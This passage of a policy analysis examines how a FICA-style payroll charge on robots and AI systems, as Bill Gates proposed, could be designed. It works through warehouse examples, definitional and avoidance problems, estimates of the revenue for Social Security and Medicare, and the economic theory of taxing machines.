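The charge could also overcorrect, because the price of a machine already includes some payroll tax. Suppose half of the $50,000 machine's cost comes from employing American engineers and factory workers who earn less than the Social Security ceiling. They and their employers have already paid about $3,550 in FICA. Adding $7,650 would bring the total to about $11,200, well above the tax on the worker. A robot built in China would not be charged twice, because its makers pay no FICA. To treat machines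 and workers equally, the government would therefore have to know who made each machine and where. Otherwise it would have to accept a charge that was only roughly equal.

FICA also partly pays for future benefits, although Acemoglu and colleagues count all of it as tax. If the worker earning $50,000 values those benefits at $3,825 a year, the job is worth $50,000 to them before income tax, not $46,175. The employer's calculation stays the same, but the true tax on the job is only $3,825. A $7,650 charge on the machine would then be too high and would stop employers from buying some machines that really are cheaper than the worker.

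Wages may also adjust. If workers bear the employer share through lower pay, abolishing FICA would eventually raise their wages and leave the employer's costs roughly where they are now. The payroll tax would then give machines an advantage much smaller than the $7,650. Competition from machines could also push wages down. A worker competing with a $50,000 machine might keep the job by accepting a wage of about $46,450, which would bring the employer's cost down to $50,000. Taxing the machine would then protect the worker's pay rather than the job.

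## How could FICA be charged on a robot or an AI system?

Congress cannot simply extend FICA to robots, because the tax is a percentage of wages and a robot earns none. Congress could instead assign the machine an imputed wage and tax that, or charge the company for each displaced worker, for the fall in its payroll, for each machine or for each unit of output. Depending on the method, the extra bill for one small warehouse could be anything from nothing to $76,500 a year.

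### Why existing law does not cover machines

The Internal Revenue Code (*§ 3121. Definitions*) defines wages as "all remuneration for employment", and employment as service "by an employee for the person employing him". A robot that moves boxes may perform a service, but it is not an employee and nobody pays it. The Social Security ceiling also depends on how much an employer has paid "to an individual" during the year. The tax lawyer Kovacev adds in *A Taxing Dilemma* that the Code's definition of a taxpayer covers people, trusts, estates, partnerships, associations and companies, which leaves out robots.

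Congress could make robots and AI systems taxpayers. Oberson (2017), in *How taxing robots could help bridge future revenue gaps*, notes that governments have created new kinds of legal person before. Oberson, a professor of tax law in Geneva, would first tax companies that use robots and might later make the robots taxpayers. CDBF's *Taxing artificial intelligence*, a later statement of his proposal, sets four conditions for that second stage: the AI system must be autonomous, have its own assets, be identifiable and remain under human control. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a law professor at the University of Michigan, predicts in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* that many technology companies will put autonomous AI systems inside corporate shells anyway, to limit their liability.

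Kovacev thinks legal personhood for robots would change little, because the money would still come from the people who control the machine. He seems to be right about FICA, since a robot with its own tax number would still have no wage to tax.

### Giving the machine an imputed wage

Suppose a warehouse employs ten workers at $50,000 each. The company and the workers together owe $76,500 in FICA taxes on the $500,000 payroll. The owner then replaces all ten with four robots and two technicians, who earn $70,000 each. Payroll falls to $140,000 and FICA falls to $21,420.

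Oberson suggested taxing the "imputed hypothetical salary" that robots would receive if they were people doing equivalent work. He modeled this on Switzerland's income tax on the rent homeowners save by living in their own homes, since a company using robots similarly saves salaries. In 2017 he proposed an income tax on the imputed salary and expected that social security contributions would follow once the law recognized a robot's own ability to pay. In the CDBF version, contributions could apply from the start and the company would pay them, which would be very close to FICA for robots.

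The warehouse robots do the work of ten people, so their imputed wages could be $500,000, or $125,000 per robot, and the total charge would be $76,500. But Oberson's essay in *The Taxation of Robots* (Durán-Cabré, Daubanes and colleagues, 2019) also describes the base as the company's saving on salaries. The warehouse still pays its technicians $140,000, so it saves $360,000, and the charge would be $55,080. Congress would have to specify which base to use.

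Dimitropoulou (2024), in *Robot Taxation*, finds hypothetical salaries an inappropriate tax base, partly because a worker's salary is larger than the employer's gain from replacing that worker. With the employer share of FICA, the ten workers cost $538,250 a year. If the robots and technicians cost about $488,000, the owner gains about $50,000, but the imputed salaries are ten times that. This is a strong argument against taxing the imputed salary as income. It has less force against a payroll tax, because FICA has never depended on how much an employer gains from a worker, and even a company that is losing money owes it on every wage.

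Somebody also has to work out what salary to tax, a difficulty the legal scholar Harpaz raises, according to Eyal (2026) in *SSRN Review Roundup*. For the first few years, the ten workers' old pay would be a good guide. After that, the government would probably have to use an average wage for the occupation, which would overcharge warehouses in low-wage towns. Oberson suggests a fixed lump sum, which would be simpler but even less accurate.

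### Charging for lost jobs or lost payroll

Congress could avoid valuing the robot's work by taxing layoffs instead. *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (Abbott and Bogenschneider, 2018) proposes an "automation tax" modeled on state unemployment insurance. Many states already track layoffs and make employers with more of them pay higher contributions. The federal government could collect the states' figures and add a tax for layoffs that the Treasury attributed to automation.

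At $7,650 per displaced worker, the warehouse would owe $76,500 on top of the $21,420 for its technicians. The total, $97,920, is 28% more than the warehouse owed when it employed ten people. Subtracting the two new jobs from the ten lost ones would reduce the charge to $61,200 and the total to $82,620. Congress would also have to decide how long the charge should last, since a layoff happens once but FICA is due for as long as a job exists.

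Abbott and Bogenschneider expect companies to rush through layoffs before such a law takes effect, so they would measure employment from an earlier date. Establishing the cause of a layoff may be harder. Kovacev asks what happens when a company buys a robot without firing anyone, or lays off low-skill workers and hires skilled ones to work with the robot. Each case would require a subjective judgment, which he expects companies to exploit. A warehouse owner could also eliminate ten jobs without layoffs by not replacing workers as they leave.

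If the charge were based on lost payroll, the government wouldn't need to establish why the payroll fell. It would compare a company's payroll with its payroll in a base year, adjusted for wage growth, and charge 15.3% of the difference. The warehouse's payroll has fallen by $360,000, so it would owe $55,080, bringing its total payment back to $76,500. Jobs lost through normal turnover would count, and the technicians' pay would reduce the bill.

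This charge wrongly treats every fall in payroll as automation. If the original warehouse lost half its customers and let five workers go, it would owe $38,250 when it could least afford it. Congress could exempt companies whose sales had fallen by as much as their payroll, but an owner who automated during a recession might then avoid the charge.

### Companies that never employed the workers

Suppose a rival opens next door with the same four robots and two technicians. It has displaced nobody and has no earlier payroll, so it owes only the $21,420 on its technicians' wages. The older warehouse pays $55,080 or $76,500 more each year for an identical operation because it once employed ten people.

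This is a serious flaw, since Gates expects start-ups to automate even where established companies hold back. The charges might also discourage hiring, because each worker an owner hires today would add to the tax due if a machine later replaced them.

Abbott and Bogenschneider's "corporate self-employment tax" would resemble the payroll tax that self-employed people pay, but companies would owe it for work they do without employees. Whether a company owed the tax would depend on the ratio of its profits to its total spending on employees, not on its history. If the Treasury found that ratio to be above a threshold based on industry standards, the company would owe extra tax on its profits, designed to match the wage taxes it had avoided.

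If each warehouse made $280,000 in profit and paid its technicians $140,000, both would have a profit-to-pay ratio of 2 and owe the same tax. When the older warehouse made $100,000 in profit and paid ten workers $500,000, its ratio was 0.2, and it would probably have owed nothing.

William Meisel had earlier proposed a similar tax based on sales per employee, because companies can manipulate profits more easily than revenue. He would count only sales and employees inside the country that charges the tax. Abbott and Bogenschneider reply that a tax on sales would fall heavily on discount retailers, which sell a lot but earn thin margins. Both criticisms seem fair. Strong competition is also a problem for a tax based on profits. If the two warehouses cut their prices until their profits were close to zero, the tax would raise almost nothing and would not replace the lost FICA. An industry threshold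 could have the same effect, because the normal ratio rises as the whole industry automates.

The article's other proposals would change existing taxes rather than tax a machine's work as though it were labor. Congress could deny highly automated companies deductions for equipment and raise the corporate tax rate, and states could end their sales tax exemptions for equipment. Abbott and Bogenschneider accept that denying deductions would not make up for the shrinking wage base that funds social insurance. They also suggest abolishing the employer share of FICA, so that employers would owe no payroll tax on either people or machines. They warn that this would make Social Security insolvent sooner unless other money replaced the lost revenue.

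### Counting machines or output

If the government treated each robot as one worker on $50,000, both warehouses would owe an extra $30,600. Oberson compares a charge per machine to a tax on cars, boats or planes. The charge would be fairly easy to collect once the government had a register of robots.

But the number of robots is a poor measure of how much work they do. If the owner replaced the four robots with two larger ones that handled the same volume, the charge would halve. Kovacev adds that a small family business would be less able to absorb a tax per robot than a Fortune 500 company, since both would pay the same amount per robot. With software, it is unclear what to count, because one AI service can answer a single call or thousands at once.

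A charge per unit of output would fall on whichever company does the work. Suppose the ten workers used to handle a million parcels a year, which comes to 7.65 cents of FICA per parcel. The government could charge that amount on every parcel and let companies subtract the FICA taxes they and their workers had already paid. A warehouse with ten workers would owe nothing extra. The automated warehouse and its new rival would each owe $55,080, and a company that lost customers would owe less.

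| Rule | Extra charge on the older warehouse | Total, including FICA on its technicians | Extra charge on the new rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | $0 | $21,420 | $0 |
| Imputed wages of $500,000 | $76,500 | $97,920 | $76,500 |
| $7,650 per displaced worker | $76,500 | $97,920 | $0 |
| 15.3% of lost payroll | $55,080 | $76,500 | $0 |
| Each robot counted as one worker | $30,600 | $52,020 | $30,600 |
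| 7.65 cents per parcel, less FICA paid | $55,080 | $76,500 | $55,080 |

Setting the rate would be difficult. A letter takes less work to handle than a refrigerator, so the government would need several rates for warehouses alone. The right rate also depends on how productive people are. If better forklifts had allowed five workers to handle the million parcels, FICA would have fallen to about 3.8 cents a parcel without any robots. If the government kept the old rate, it would be taxing forklifts, but if it lowered the rate whenever technology reduced the labor needed per parcel, robots would eventually bring the rate close to zero.

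Measuring time instead of output creates a different problem, because the levy shrinks as the AI gets faster. The Korea Times (2026) gives the example of a law firm that replaces 25 paralegals, each earning $65,000 a year, or $32.50 an hour, with an AI system. If the firm uses 50,000 "AI-hours" a year, a 15% levy on the equivalent wages raises $243,750, slightly less than FICA would. However, 25 full-time paralegals also work 50,000 hours a year, so the example assumes that the AI is no faster than they are. If it reviewed the same contracts in 500 hours, the levy would raise only about $2,440. A charge per contract would raise the same amount at either speed.

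*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers a tax on each automated task and presents automation as easier to measure. Tax authorities can require companies to report their automation, then check the reports against payroll records and audits of company purchases. This could give a reasonable estimate of the share of a company's work done by machines. The government would still need to assign a wage to each task to charge the equivalent of FICA.

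### What counts as a robot?

Dimitropoulou, following the international engineering standard ISO 8373, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine that can manipulate objects, moves in three or more axes and can be adapted to different uses. Four robotic arms in a warehouse would qualify. A driverless cart that carries shelves but can't grip anything probably wouldn't, and an AI system that answers the phone certainly wouldn't.

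Legal definitions vary more. Nathalie Nevejans's definition, which Dimitropoulou cites, covers only physical machines that can analyze their surroundings, make decisions and learn. That excludes all software, and arguably a factory arm that repeats the same movement all day. Andrea Bertolini's definition includes software and machines under direct human control, so an ordinary spreadsheet might count. Dimitropoulou concludes that it is "fruitless" to look for a single definition based on technical features or business uses. She thinks a special tax on robots is hard to apply and that governments should instead reconsider business taxes more broadly.

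Kovacev recounts a case about the restaurant chain Chuck E. Cheese that shows how courts might struggle with such definitions. Maryland allowed counties to tax venues that served food or drink and offered a "performance". The state tried to collect this tax from three restaurants where mechanical characters, including a mouse, played music. The court ruled that a pre-programmed robot, like a jukebox, could not perform a piece of music because a performance required human skill. Kovacev wonders whether the answer would change if the mouse composed its own songs.

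Oberson proposes a "form neutral" definition that would cover both robots and software, based on how autonomous the system was and how it affected human work. Bret Bogenschneider told Transformer that autonomous AI agents might be easier to define than older robots, which only follow instructions. That may be true of the most capable agents, but autonomy comes in degrees. A company could hire one person to click "approve" on thousands of decisions and argue that its system was just a tool.

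Kisska-Schulze and Mock (2021), in *The Robotic Revolution*, argue that no definition of a robot would work for tax purposes and that Congress should not tax robots. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that other scholars have similar doubts about whether governments could define and administer such taxes. The difficulty of defining a robot is close to a decisive objection to a charge per machine. It matters much less for charges on lost payroll, profits per dollar of pay or output, because those laws would not need to use the word "robot".

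### Software that does part of a job

In the collection by Durán-Cabré and colleagues, the economists Julien Daubanes and Pierre-Yves Yanni point out that most jobs combine tasks that machines can easily do with others that they can't. Suppose an AI system takes over a fifth of the work of 50 clerks. That is equivalent to ten jobs, but the system hasn't taken over any one clerk's whole job. The company might let ten clerks go, or keep all 50 and serve more customers.

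The best approach is probably to wait and see how payroll changes. If ten of the 50 clerks leave, FICA revenue falls by $76,500, and a charge on lost payroll would recover it without anyone having to trace the departures to the software. If all 50 stay on the same pay, no revenue is lost and no charge is due.

The same approach works for many tools that help people do more. Spencer Bastani, an economist, told Transformer that it is hard to separate technology that replaces labor from technology that makes capital more productive. He added that if a tool makes him more productive and his salary rises, the government collects more labor tax. If a powered exoskeleton helps a warehouse worker raise his pay from $50,000 to $60,000, the government collects another $1,530 in FICA. A charge per machine might tax the exoskeleton as well.

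A charge on output can go wrong here too. If the ten original workers used better tools to handle 1.2 million parcels for the same pay, the charge at 7.65 cents per parcel would be $91,800. After subtracting their FICA, the company would owe $15,300 for automation even though it still employed all ten people. The government could exempt companies that had not reduced their staff, but it would then have to look at each company's history again. Lowering the rate as human workers became more productive would be better, but it would require regular surveys of warehouses that still employed them, and there would be fewer to survey as those warehouses closed.

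### Work that people no longer do

An imputed wage is hardest to justify for work that has no human equivalent. Few employers still hire elevator operators, so there is no good current wage to assign to an automatic elevator. The government could take the last reliable wage and raise it each year in line with average pay, but that figure would become less meaningful over time. It would also be strange to charge FICA in 2026 on a job that largely disappeared generations ago.

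Some work was never practical for people to do. An AI system might check each card payment in the country for fraud in a fraction of a second. Valuing this work at the wages of the clerks needed to do it by hand would give an enormous figure, even though nobody would have hired them.

A sensible law would therefore cover only work that people were doing for pay on a chosen date, and the charge on each kind of work would expire after some years. This would exclude both the elevator and most of the fraud checks. But the tax would gradually stop raising money, even if machines were doing more of the economy's work than ever. Gates wants to protect workers during a transition, which fits a temporary charge, but he also wants to replace lost revenue, which may require a permanent one.

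### AI vendors and relabeling

The warehouse could avoid a charge on its robots by paying a logistics company to handle the parcels with the logistics company's robots, just as a bank might replace its call center with a subscription to an AI service. A charge on lost payroll would still apply to the warehouse or bank. But it would also apply if the contractor employed ten people to do the work, so FICA would be charged twice on those ten jobs. To prevent this, the customer would need a credit for the payroll tax its contractor paid.

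A tax on the vendor is harder to enforce if the vendor is abroad. Kovacev warns that companies could move their robots to another state or country. If the tax applied to income from robots, the government would have to decide how much of a company's income came from machines rather than people. He compares this to transfer pricing, the rules for setting prices between related companies, which often leads to long and expensive disputes.

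It would probably be easier to collect the charge from the American customer. The Internal Revenue Code already moves payroll tax liability in a similar way. It generally treats an insurer or other third party that makes certain sick-pay payments to a worker as the employer for that pay. Congress could similarly make a company that buys automated work responsible for the tax on it. The work would still be hard to value, partly because a fee for AI services often covers many different tasks.

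Companies could also try to avoid the tax by registering a robot as ordinary conveyor equipment, describing layoffs as early retirements, or selling the warehouse to a new company with no payroll history. An existing rule in the tax code could help address such sales. When one employer buys substantially all of another's business property and keeps a worker, the wages the old employer paid that year count toward the worker's Social Security wage ceiling as if the new employer had paid them. Congress could similarly transfer a company's payroll history to the buyer.

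Payroll figures are harder to disguise than a machine's purpose, partly because workers want the government to record their earnings correctly. Audits could catch some other forms of avoidance, but they wouldn't catch a start-up that has never employed anyone, because it isn't relabeling anything. Only a charge that doesn't depend on a company's history would cover that start-up.

### Which version fits Gates's words?

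A charge per unit of output fits best, because it comes closest to taxing the "unit of labor" that Gates described in the 2026 interview. Under it, the two automated warehouses pay the same tax for the same number of parcels, and each pays as much in total as a warehouse with ten workers.

Charging FICA on an imputed wage most closely matches the factory-worker example Gates gave Delaney in 2017. It could also fit the 2026 version of his proposal if new companies owed the tax and could deduct the wages of people they employed to do part of the same work. Charges for displaced workers or lost payroll fit less well because identical warehouses would owe different amounts, depending on how many workers or how much payroll each had cut. A charge per robot would depend on the number of machines rather than the labor they replace.

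A charge on lost payroll would be much easier to introduce than a charge on output, because the government already collects most of the necessary information. An output charge would require thousands of decisions about what to count and how much human labor each unit would have taken. Congress could apply the output charge first to work that is easy to count, such as parcels sorted, calls answered or miles driven, but that would leave out much of the paralegal work and software engineering that Gates expects AI to take over early.

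## How much could it raise for Social Security and Medicare?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what Gates's charge would raise, but FICA rates give a rough guide. A million jobs paying $70,000 each bring in about $10.7 billion a year, or about 0.6% of current payroll tax revenue. A matching charge on the machines that replaced those workers could raise up to that much. The charge could protect Social Security and Medicare from losses caused by automation, but it would do little about their existing shortfall.

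### What payroll taxes raise now

About 185 million people paid Social Security payroll tax in 2025. The trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) gives the latest figures for the trust funds that receive FICA taxes.

| Trust fund | Payroll tax, 2025 | Share of the fund's income | Reserves run out | Benefits it could then pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement and survivors | $1,130.7 billion | 91% | Late 2032 | 78% |
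| Disability | $191.9 billion | 96% | Not before 2100 | All |
| Medicare hospital insurance | $403.2 billion | 87% | Spring 2033 | 89% |

The total of $1.73 trillion is about a third of the $5.24 trillion in federal receipts that *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (Burns, 2026) reports for fiscal 2025. Medicare's coverage for doctors and prescription drugs is outside this system because premiums and general federal revenue pay for most of it.

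If Congress let the two Social Security funds share their money, their reserves would last until the third quarter of 2034, and income would then cover 83% of benefits. The retirement fund already spent $200 billion more than it received in 2025. CRFB's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) puts Social Security's 75-year shortfall at $31 trillion in today's money, or 4.42% of taxable payroll. The outlook worsened this year mainly because the trustees now expect fewer births and less immigration.

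AI plays very little part in these projections. A Social Security Administration spokesperson, discussing an earlier report, told Barron's that the trustees make no explicit assumption about future technology, though their productivity forecast implies one. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*

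### What a million lost jobs would cost

A worker earning $70,000 a year and their employer together owe $10,710 a year in FICA taxes. If a million people lost such jobs and none worked again, Social Security's retirement fund would lose $7.42 billion a year, its disability fund $1.26 billion and Medicare $2.03 billion, for a total of $10.71 billion.

A loss of this size would be hard to spot in the official figures. Employers send withheld income tax and payroll tax to the Treasury together, and the Treasury divides the money using estimates and corrects the split later. In 2024 its corrections moved $34 billion from income tax to payroll tax, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025).

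The loss would not change the depletion dates much either. If the million jobs disappeared at the start of 2027, the retirement fund would have about $45 billion less at the end of 2032. It already draws down its reserves by $200 billion a year, so the money would run out less than three months earlier.

Many of the million would find other work, though often for less pay. Suppose 750,000 found jobs paying 20% less, or $56,000. They and their new employers would pay $6.43 billion in FICA taxes, which would cut the loss to $4.28 billion. Studies that Dynan and colleagues review suggest that lower pay is a realistic assumption. People who lose jobs often earn less for years, and one study finds larger long-term losses when technology caused the job loss. Ten years after telephone companies installed mechanical switches, their former operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or to have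 stopped working.

Taxes on higher profits would also replace some of the lost revenue. A worker earning $70,000 costs a company $75,355 a year, including the employer share of FICA. If a machine does the job for $50,000, the company makes an extra $25,355 and owes $5,325 more in corporate tax. For a million jobs, that is $5.3 billion, or about half the lost FICA. But corporate tax doesn't go to the Social Security and Medicare trust funds, so the funds would still be short unless Congress transferred the money. If competition forced companies to pass the savings on to customers, there would be little extra profit to tax.

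A FICA charge on machines would not replace the income tax that workers pay. At the 10% average rate that Acemoglu and colleagues use, a million workers on $70,000 pay $7 billion a year in income tax. Their jobs bring in $17.7 billion a year in income and FICA taxes combined, and the charge would replace only about 60% of that. It would replace a smaller share for highly paid work, because income tax rates rise with pay while Social Security tax stops at the ceiling. A single lawyer on $300,000 generates $32,478 in FICA taxes but owes far more in income tax. Gates expects office jobs to go early, so the loss of income tax could be large.

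### Would growth make up for the lost taxes?

Most of the 2026 estimates suggest that AI would raise total federal revenue, though by less than one would expect from the extra growth. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale project that rapid AI growth could raise revenue by up to $216 billion a year, or 3.3%, by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that this scenario assumes the economy grows 3.3% a year and workers' share of income falls. With slower AI growth, revenue would barely change.

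Iselin and Nunn find that the revenue gain would be roughly twice as large if workers kept their current share of income. The shift from wages to more lightly taxed profits would therefore cost the government about $216 billion a year. This is probably the closest published figure to the shortfall Gates wants to cover, although it includes all the taxes in their model and measures revenue the government would fail to gain rather than revenue it would lose.

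Dynan and colleagues reach a similar result over 30 years. In their most severe scenario, productivity growth is a full percentage point higher each year, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Federal debt ends up 49% of GDP lower than in the CBO's forecast. If the extra income went to both capital and well-paid workers, debt would be 94% of GDP lower. The results differ because Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 15% on the extra capital income and 25.9% on income shared between capital and labor. The 15% is a rough average that includes an allowance for tax evasion, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

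Price and Suresh (2026) are more pessimistic in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*. They simulate AI replacing either all human labor or 10% of the workforce, and vary whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI is expensive or sells at cost. In their simulations, higher corporate tax receipts don't make up for lost taxes on workers, and corporate rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. Even if displaced workers find jobs with similar pay, the government suffers a shock equivalent to a recession. If AI is cheap, falling prices and thin profits could reduce revenue further. They note that individual income and payroll taxes supplied 84% of federal revenue in 2024, and describe both as taxes on labor income. This slightly overstates the risk because individual income tax also covers dividends and capital gains.

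The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research group, disagrees. ITIF (2026) argues that labor's share of income, which it puts at 57%, would have to fall sharply before tax revenue fell below today's level, because the economy would keep growing. That is a fair point about total revenue, but the trust funds need more than today's revenue because benefit costs are rising. The funds also depend on wages. In a year when the economy grew 5% in dollar terms, total wages would still fall if labor's share dropped from 57% to below about 54%.

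In another of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, the richest fifth of households receive all the gains from AI. Income tax revenue and total revenue rise, but payroll tax revenue falls because more earnings are above the Social Security ceiling. Wage growth for all workers would help the funds at first, but Reason (2026) points out that higher lifetime earnings also lead to higher pensions.

AI might also increase the number of pensioners. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a working paper by economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve, finds that a very large rise in productivity could cut yearly deficits from about 6% of GDP to 2%. Longer lives, fewer workers, lighter taxes on capital, higher interest rates and an arms race could cancel more than half the improvement. Bove (2026) reports in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* that the paper's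 disruptive scenario has about 6 million fewer people working by 2036 and 3 million more of retirement age. At the average payment in 2025, 3 million more pensioners would cost about $69 billion a year. If the 6 million lost jobs each paid $70,000, the lost FICA taxes would come to $64 billion a year. Longer lives could therefore strain the funds about as much as the job losses, and a charge on machines that only replaced lost payroll tax would not cover the extra pensions.

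### What Gates's charge might raise

Nobody can say how much machine work the charge would cover, because there is no official definition of a "unit of labor". The table shows what the charge would raise at $10,710 per job under several assumptions about how many jobs are lost. The estimates use today's wages and assume that no employer avoids the charge.

| Jobs replaced | Revenue per year | Share of 2025 payroll tax |
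|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | $1.4 billion | 0.1% |
| 1 million | $10.7 billion | 0.6% |
| 6 million | $64 billion | 3.7% |
| 10.2 million | $109 billion | 6.3% |
| 17 million | $182 billion | 10.5% |

The first row uses the tracking site Jobloss.ai's count of AI-related job losses since January 2025, as cited by TechSpot. The 6 million figure comes from the Brookings and Federal Reserve scenario. The last two rows apply Dynan and colleagues' 6% fall in the number of workers and Price and Suresh's 10% displacement to a labor force of about 170 million. None of these scenarios is a forecast of how many jobs AI will replace.

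The federal budget as a whole would gain less than the trust funds. If companies could deduct the charge, the $10.7 billion collected on a million jobs would reduce corporate tax by up to $2.2 billion, leaving a net gain of about $8.5 billion.

If none of the displaced workers found new jobs, the charge would only restore what the funds had lost. If some did, the funds would gain, because they would collect from both the machine and the worker. For example, if 750,000 of the million found new jobs at $56,000, the funds would collect $17.1 billion a year, compared with $10.7 billion before automation.

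The Social Security and Medicare Trustees expect Social Security to spend $204 billion more than it receives in 2026. The Social Security part of the charge is $8,680 per job, so machines would have to take over about 23.5 million jobs to cover that gap, and everyone they replaced would have to find another job at the same pay.

The yield of a token tax is just as uncertain. A 10% tax on AI sales would need $107 billion of taxable sales to match the FICA from a million jobs. The Cato Institute (2026), which favors low taxes, argues that taxing the capital behind AI would raise little because the tax base is too small and would shrink too quickly when taxed. If AI replaced workers on the scale that Gates fears, the base would be larger because companies would be spending far more on AI, but AI companies could still move their computers abroad.

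### Why deterring automation reduces the yield

Gates's two aims, slowing automation and raising money, conflict because a company that keeps its workers pays no charge on machines.

Suppose employers could automate a million jobs that each pay $70,000 a year. Each worker costs the employer $75,355 a year, and the machine to replace each one costs between $25,355 and $75,355 a year, with these costs spread evenly across that range. Suppose also that nobody who loses a job finds another.

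| Charge per job | Jobs automated | Charge on machines | FICA from remaining workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10,710 (equal to FICA) | 785,800 | $8.4 billion | $2.3 billion | $10.7 billion |
| $25,000 | 500,000 | $12.5 billion | $5.4 billion | $17.9 billion |
| $40,000 | 200,000 | $8.0 billion | $8.6 billion | $16.6 billion |
| $50,000 | 0 | $0 | $10.7 billion | $10.7 billion |

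The charge raises the most money at $25,000, when employers automate half the jobs. A higher charge protects more workers but raises less, and at $50,000 it saves every job and raises nothing. The $25,000 figure depends on the assumed machine costs, but any charge high enough to stop all automation will raise no money.

Gates's proposed equal rate largely avoids this conflict for Social Security and Medicare. At $10,710 per job, the funds in this example receive $10.7 billion whether employers use people or machines. A higher charge could also pay for retraining, as long as it didn't stop too many employers from automating.

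If machines were cheaper, the charge would deter less automation and raise more revenue. If every machine in the example cost $20,000 less, the most expensive would cost $55,355, or $66,065 with a FICA-sized charge. That is still less than the worker costs, so employers would automate all one million jobs and owe the full $10.7 billion.

### Why a machine's contributions go further

A machine never claims benefits, so all of its FICA payments can go to people. The displaced worker's future claim may also shrink. Dynan and colleagues warn that people out of work for several years would receive smaller Social Security benefits unless Congress changed the formula.

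Social Security bases a pension on a worker's 35 highest-earning years. For someone who would otherwise have earned $70,000 in each of those years, adjusted for wage growth, each year without earnings lowers the pension by about $640 a year. If a million such workers each lost ten years of earnings, the retirement fund would eventually pay them about $6.4 billion a year less. If the machines that replaced them were taxed the same amount as the workers would have been, the fund would collect as much and pay out less, so its finances would be stronger than if the workers had kept their jobs.

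That gain comes from smaller pensions for people who have already lost their wages. If Congress credited the machine's payments to their earnings records, Social Security would owe them larger pensions and lose the saving. If displaced workers quickly found similar jobs, they would keep building up their pensions as before, and the machine's payments would be extra money for the fund.

Paying for benefits this way might also make them politically easier to cut. Dynan and colleagues note that Americans generally see Social Security and Medicare as earned through workers' contributions, which makes the programs harder to cut than other benefits. If much of the money came from taxes on robots, voters might be less likely to see them that way.

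## When does economic theory support taxing machines?

Economists usually advise governments not to tax machines, because companies use them to make other things and taxing them wastes resources. Several models published since 2017 support a tax on robots, but a small one, often around 5% of the robot's price, that usually falls over time. Justifying a charge as large as FICA requires a stronger assumption, for example that displaced workers stay out of work or that Congress can't change the income tax.

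### Why the standard result rules out a robot tax

The standard case against a robot tax comes from a 1971 article by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government should preserve production efficiency even if its other taxes distort what people buy and how much they work. Production efficiency means that companies make goods with the lowest-cost mix of real resources, undistorted by taxes on inputs.

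Let *c* be the cost of making a robot and *MP* the value of what the last robot adds to output. Without a tax, companies buy robots until *MP* = *c*, which is efficient. A tax at rate *t* makes them stop earlier, where *MP* = (1 + *t*)*c*. If a robot costs $40,000 a year and the tax is 10%, companies reject any robot that would add less than $44,000. A robot that would have added $43,000 never gets built, and society loses $3,000.

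Other taxes have costs too, so this alone doesn't show that the robot tax is worse. Diamond and Mirrlees argue that other taxes can do whatever a robot tax does without the lost output, because a government can separate the prices companies face, *p*, from the prices households face, *q*. Households decide how much to work and buy based on *q*, which includes their after-tax wages. If a robot tax had reduced output, the government could abolish it and adjust taxes on wages and sales to keep *q* unchanged. People would work as much as before, but companies would produce more with that work, and the government could use the extra output to cut somebody's taxes.

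The result applies to robots that companies buy as inputs. A robot vacuum cleaner that a household buys is a final good, and the government can tax it like any other.

The result also conflicts with the idea that equal work should carry equal tax. In the earlier example, a $50,000 machine replaces a worker who costs $53,825 and would accept $46,175. If the worker soon finds a similar job, the $50,000 machine has freed up about $53,825 worth of work for another employer. The payroll tax may discourage some people from working, but it hasn't made the first company waste anything. If the worker never finds another job, a $50,000 machine is doing what a person would have done for $46,175. Diamond and Mirrlees's result assumes that labor markets work well enough for the worker to find a similar job soon.

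It also assumes that companies compete, that they don't impose costs on outsiders, and that they make no pure profits that escape tax. The assumption that matters most for robots is about which taxes the government can use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles explain in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that the government must be able to influence every relative price, which includes taxing different kinds of labor at different rates. It would need to tax cashiers and engineers at different rates even when they earned the same amount, which income taxes generally don't do.

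### How a robot tax can narrow the wage gap

Guerreiro and colleagues divide workers into routine workers, who compete with robots, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. "Robots" here means any technology with those two effects, including software. In their model, the government can see how much people earn, but not how many hours they work or which group they belong to.

Suppose routine workers earn $25 an hour and non-routine workers earn $40, and the government wants to help people who make $50,000 a year. A routine worker needs 2,000 hours to earn that much. A non-routine worker needs only 1,250 and may cut back to that if the help is generous enough, which limits how much the government can offer.

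A robot tax raises demand for routine workers and lowers it for non-routine workers. If their wages move to $26 and $39 an hour, a routine worker earns $52,000 in 2,000 hours, and a non-routine worker now needs 1,333 hours to earn the same amount. This makes it less attractive for non-routine workers to cut their hours and earn only what a routine worker does, so the government can help routine workers more.

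Taxing robots to reduce wage inequality works only if robots change skilled workers' pay relative to unskilled workers' pay. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that production should stay efficient if the two groups are perfect substitutes, so that one skilled worker is always worth, say, 1.6 unskilled ones. A robot tax can't change that ratio. Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that the result can fail when workers are not perfect substitutes.

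In the simplest version of the model, robots and routine workers can do the same tasks, so the routine wage equals the cost of a robot including tax, (1 + *t*)*c*. A 5% tax therefore raises routine wages by 5%. The tax also lowers non-routine wages by about 5% if non-routine workers' share of income is 48%, the value Guerreiro and colleagues use.

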